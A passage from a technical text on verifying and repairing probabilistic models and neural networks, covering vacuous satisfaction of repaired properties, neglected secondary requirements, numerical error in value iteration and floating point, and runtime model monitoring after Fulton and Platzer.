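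One can test for antecedent failure here by replacing "eventually stops" with "false" and running the checker again. If the property still holds, the model never meets an obstacle. *LASA* (2025) cites a proof that checking for vacuity takes polynomial time when each part of the formula occurs only once, but can be much harder when a part occurs several times. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that such checks are now a standard step in commercial model checkers.

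Repair makes this fault more likely because any small change that makes φ true is acceptable. Data repair could drop every trace in which the robot meets an obstacle, and the relearned model would then satisfy the requirement vacuously. Model repair can't remove the transition to the obstacle, but it can make it so rare that any bound on the total probability of a collision holds. One way to prevent this is to bound the probability of a collision from the state "obstacle ahead", for example at 0.5, so that how often the robot meets an obstacle doesn't affect the result.

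Property 2 for the ACAS Xu neural networks forbids giving "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Ma and colleagues use a stricter version that requires it to have the best score. A network that always advises "clear of conflict" satisfies both versions, and would do so under any other condition on the intruder. Testing the repaired network on inputs just outside the region the property covers would reveal this.

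### Properties left off the list

A proof of φ does not guarantee that the repaired model meets other requirements. Some repaired classifiers, for example, lose accuracy. The repair also makes the robot more likely to abandon a run. The probability is 0.10(1 − r), which rises from 0.02 before the repair to 0.05 at r = 0.5 and 0.06 at r = 0.40.

Suppose the operator also wants the robot to abandon at most 5 per cent of runs. Under the estimated model, r = 0.5 meets both requirements exactly. But every run with an obstacle ends in either a collision or an abandoned run, so the two probabilities add up to the hazard rate. If that rate is above 0.10, no value of r can meet both requirements. The optimisation would therefore be infeasible with the second requirement added and the upper limit of 0.125 used. The designers would then have to give the robot another option, such as driving around obstacles.

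### Numerical error in the checker

The checker's results can also be slightly wrong, because it rounds numbers and stops after a limited number of steps. Puggelli and colleagues allow for this by calling their algorithm correct if its probabilities are within a chosen error of the true ones. A repair that lies exactly on the bound can pass or fail because of that error.

The standard method for calculating MDP probabilities in most current tools is *value iteration*, which finds the probability of reaching a target within one step, then within two steps, and so on. The results rise towards the true probability, so stopping early gives a figure that is too low. When the property sets an upper bound, a model that violates it can therefore appear to satisfy it.

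The two-exit chain from the first section shows how large the error can be. At each step, the chain leaves through the bad exit with probability 0.001, and the true probability that it eventually does so is 0.5. A program that stops when a further step adds less than 0.0001 returns about 0.45, so it would wrongly accept an upper bound of 0.46. Kueffner and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to calculate falling upper limits as well and stop only when the upper and lower limits are close together. To verify an upper bound, the checker should compare the bound with the upper limit.

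Neural-network verifiers usually model networks with exact real numbers, but computers run them with rounded ones. In the earlier small-network example, the repair for the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 gave an output of exactly 0.1 at one end, the highest permitted value. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the repaired network's output there is about 0.10000000000000003, which violates the property even though it holds in exact arithmetic. An excess this small rarely matters by itself, but rounding errors can be larger in deep networks and in formats with fewer digits.

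Requiring the output to stay below 0.099 would solve the problem here. In general, the margin must exceed the combined rounding error of the verifier and the deployed network, and the verifier should analyse the weights as the deployed network stores them. The lane-changing repair, whose rounded values narrowly missed their bound, needed the same precautions.

### Checking the assumptions at run time

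All the checks so far take place before the system runs. The guarantee depends on the model matching the real system, and *runtime monitoring* tests this by comparing the model with what actually happens. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses two kinds of monitor for controllers of physical systems such as cars. A *controller monitor* rejects any action that the verified control program doesn't allow. A *model monitor* checks whether the latest change in the system's state is consistent with the model's equations.

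Their method starts with a list of candidate models, each with its own proof that a certain control program is safe. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Remove every model that can't explain the last change in the system's state.
2. Find the actions that are safe according to all the remaining models.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions and observe the result.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe during and after learning if one of the candidate models is accurate and step 2 always leaves at least one action. The accurate model is never removed, so every chosen action is safe in reality. Removing other models loosens the restrictions on the controller, which no longer has to guard against situations that the observations have ruled out. A variant of the method chooses safe actions to distinguish between the remaining models.

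In one experiment, an adaptive cruise control has to avoid hitting the car in front, but an unknown factor changes how strongly the car responds to its commands. The method caused no crashes in 1,000 simulated training episodes, while an earlier method with a single model caused 204. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand and simplified the models for the simulation, so their proofs don't strictly cover the program they tested. They point to a verified compiler that would remove this gap.

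Assuming that at least one candidate is accurate is much weaker than trusting a single repaired model, but the assumption can still be false. If every candidate is wrong, the list may become empty. Step 2 then allows every action, because a condition on all the members of an empty list is trivially true. A practical system needs a separate rule for this case, such as stopping the vehicle.

Monitoring a probability takes longer than monitoring an equation, since a single obstacle is no evidence against a hazard rate of 0.125. If the robot's true rate were 0.20, about 100 runs would usually show that it is above 0.125. If it were 0.15, showing this would take about 550 runs, and with r = 0.40 the robot would have collided about 33 times by then. A monitor that checks the count after every run also needs a confidence sequence, which delays the warning further. The safety margin in r is still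 necessary because it limits the number of collisions before a monitor can detect that the model is wrong.
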